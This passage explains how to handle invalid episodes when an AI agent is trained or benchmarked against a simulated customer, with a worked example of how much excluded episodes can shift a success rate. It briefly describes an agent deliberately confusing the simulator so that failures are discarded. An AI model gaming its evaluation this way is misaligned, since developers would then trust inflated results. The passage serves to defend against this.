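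But an agent can cause the simulator to misbehave. A long and confusing series of questions might make it forget its goal or leave, and dropping every such episode would bring back the agent's incentive to drive customers away. An exit should count against the agent if it follows repeated, unnecessary questions, but not if the simulator just attached a stop signal to a simple "yes".

The cause of an invalid episode will often be unclear. The fairest solution is probably to rerun the task with a fresh conversation, up to a fixed number of times, and keep a record of the invalid attempt. The person or program that decides whether an episode is invalid should not see its reward, since that could bias the decision toward excusing failures and keeping lucky successes. The developer should also track the share of invalid episodes during training. If it rises while the simulator stays the same,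 the agent is probably contributing to the increase.

A benchmark developer can show how much the excluded episodes might matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes are invalid and the agent succeeds in 630 of the other 900, a success rate of 70%. Its rate over all 1,000 episodes would be 63% if every invalid episode counted as a failure and 73% if every one counted as a success. With a range that wide, a two-point lead over another agent would mean little unless both agents had faced the same invalid episodes for the same reasons.
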